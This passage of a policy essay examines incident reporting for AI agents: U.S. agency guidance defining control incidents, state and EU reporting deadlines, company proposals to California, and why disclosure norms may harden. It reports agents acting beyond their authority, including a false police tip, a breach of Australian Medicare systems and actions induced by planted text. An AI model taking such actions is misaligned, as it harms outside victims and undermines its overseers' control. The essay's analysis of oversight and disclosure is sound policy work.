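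Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in a test run by an outside body. Anthropic replied that the testers had used "deliberately permissive conditions" and had set no specific restrictions on internet use (CNN, 2026). Under the guidance, the lack of a specific restriction would not settle the matter, because the actions might still have broken an "implicit" one.

Other parts of the definition give companies more discretion. The agencies do not say how serious an action must be to count as significant, and they leave severity scores for future work. They also treat an action as instructed if an attacker induced it, for instance by planting text that the agent follows as a command. A company that blames an attacker can therefore argue that it had no control incident, however severe the harm, though it may still have a cybersecurity incident to report.

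TechRadar's article criticizes the guidance for neglecting victims, who were not training or evaluating an agent when one reached them. The agencies did write for developers, but some of the practices also cover people outside those companies. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the eighth practice asks developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. The ninth asks companies to meet their legal reporting duties first and then voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to the standards institute and the National Security Agency. The tenth asks them to tell the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

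The National Law Review article predicts that these voluntary practices will become the benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. This is plausible because American courts already accept industry standards as evidence of reasonable care. The article also advises companies to have a lawyer direct their investigations where appropriate, so that they can withhold documents from an opponent in a lawsuit. A company that adopts the practices and follows this advice could report an incident promptly but disclose very little about it.

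According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to revise its main incident-response handbook and may add a section on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions by AI systems. Many organisations outside the AI industry use the handbook, so the new definitions could reach the people whose systems are entered by AI agents.

### The reporting clocks

Several statutes and proposals set deadlines. The figures for California and New York come from The Paypers, and those for the California panel come from Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

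| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Who must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | The state |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is law; the code covers companies that signed it | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
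| Super Intelligence Force | Statement with no stated penalty | Immediately | Those affected, and federal officials |
| October guidance | Voluntary | For the public, as early as feasible | Those affected, government and the public |
| California expert panel | Recommendation of 18 November | 48 hours | Government agencies |

The European code gives developers 2 days to make a first report of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. New York's statute sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

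If these deadlines had applied to the October and Medicare cases, Anthropic would have met California's current deadline, since it told the police within 11 days of discovering the false tip, but it would have missed New York's. OpenAI would have missed both deadlines in the Medicare case. It notified New South Wales within 48 hours, the limit the panel later recommended.

The statutes would probably not have covered any of these incidents. California requires reports of *critical safety incidents*, which involve death, injury or a heightened catastrophic risk. The state defines catastrophic risk as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or damage. A false tip and a set of health statistics fall far below that threshold. Even if they had qualified, California's statute would have required the company to tell the state, but not Services Australia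 or the Philadelphia police.

The sequence also differs from the one for testing, where the statutes partly codified an existing practice. California's reporting duty took effect in January 2026, six months before the run of disclosures began, so it can't have codified a practice that hardly anyone had yet seen. Because most of the 2026 incidents fell below its reporting threshold, the disclosures are better evidence of a norm than legally required reports would be.

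All the statutory deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, not when it happens. This is fair to a company that could not have known, but it also rewards a company for not looking. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through billions of runs. If it had never searched, there would be no 29-day delay to measure, and no deadline would have started to run. Shortening the deadline strengthens the incentive not to look unless the law also requires monitoring, because it makes every discovery more burdensome.

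California's legislators had a broader purpose than warning victims. According to the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks, much of which only the companies hold, so that governments need not choose between regulating too early and too late. For this purpose, a well-investigated report on the fifteenth day may be more useful than a hurried one on the second, although the earlier report would have been better for Services Australia, which had a flaw in its portal.

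### What the companies told California

In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further safeguards for powerful AI systems. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, Anthropic submitted its proposals in a document on 15 October and OpenAI in a letter on 20 October. The companies disagreed about how to stop a dangerous system, but both supported wider incident reporting that would include cases in which a model gets around its safeguards or acts beyond its authority, even if nobody is hurt.

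Anthropic also proposed that developers publish reports at least every six months on the risks of their models, including internal models that are substantially more capable than public ones. OpenAI proposed a yearly independent audit of whether a company obeys the law and its own published rules. Either measure could reveal an incident that a company had failed to report.

Lepard would count these proposals as evidence of a custom. But each company may be willing to disclose only if the other has to, as in the dilemma version of the disclosure game. A statute would assure each company that the other must disclose.

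The governor's four experts recommended on 18 November that California expand reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. None of them works for a developer, according to the list of members in Random Lengths News. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting" into law. Anthropic welcomed the report in general terms and mentioned independent evaluation in its published comment, but not the deadline. The deadline is harder to support than wider reporting because it leaves only two days to investigate.

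### Why disclosure may harden differently

Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model without publishing test results, but when it reports no incidents, they cannot tell whether any occurred. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has a 50 per cent chance of an incident in any quarter. If it discloses one incident in five, there is still a 44 per cent chance that an incident occurred in a quarter when it reports none. If it discloses nine in ten, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. As companies become more honest, outsiders trust silence more, so a company that conceals incidents benefits more from the others' honesty.

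Distrust can also push companies to disclose. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government sites. "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked," he said. Once Australians knew what OpenAI's agent had done, a competitor's silence no longer reassured them, so Anthropic had a reason to say it had searched. The committee could not check the claim, but evaluators with access to the company's internal records could, so a norm of disclosure may need a norm of outside access to support it.

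The risks of disclosing an incident fall almost entirely on the company that discloses it. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to establish. Testing carries some of the same risk, but a good test result can help sell a model, while incident reports rarely attract buyers. The think tank GovAI, whose work Hoefer cites, recommends finding ways to encourage early and candid reporting. Legislators could, for instance, limit how others may use a prompt report in court, but they would have to do so carefully because the victim may need that report to prove a claim.

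Despite these pressures, some people are in a position to enforce disclosure. Pre-deployment testing mostly protects people who will never know it protected them, and few of them will complain if a company skips it. An incident that reaches an outside system, however, has an identifiable victim with a grievance. The Philadelphia police and the Australian government could say that Anthropic and OpenAI had wronged them in particular, and both were heard publicly. They had the standing to hold someone to account that Postema thinks a customary norm requires.

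Victims of an incident can mainly claim a right to be told about it, and they may not want anyone else to know. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, in some cases because they had asked it not to. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. Telling victims privately could therefore become a firm norm while both companies and victims remain reluctant to tell the public.

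Disclosure of near-misses has the weakest support. A near-miss leaves no victim to complain, and a company that reports one volunteers evidence of a flaw that nobody else would have found. Yet near-misses give warning before anyone is harmed, and the same failure may recur with worse results. Developers may well come to feel obliged to tell a hospital that an agent has entered its records, but still not disclose that an agent almost did, unless a statute requires the disclosure or protects companies that make it.
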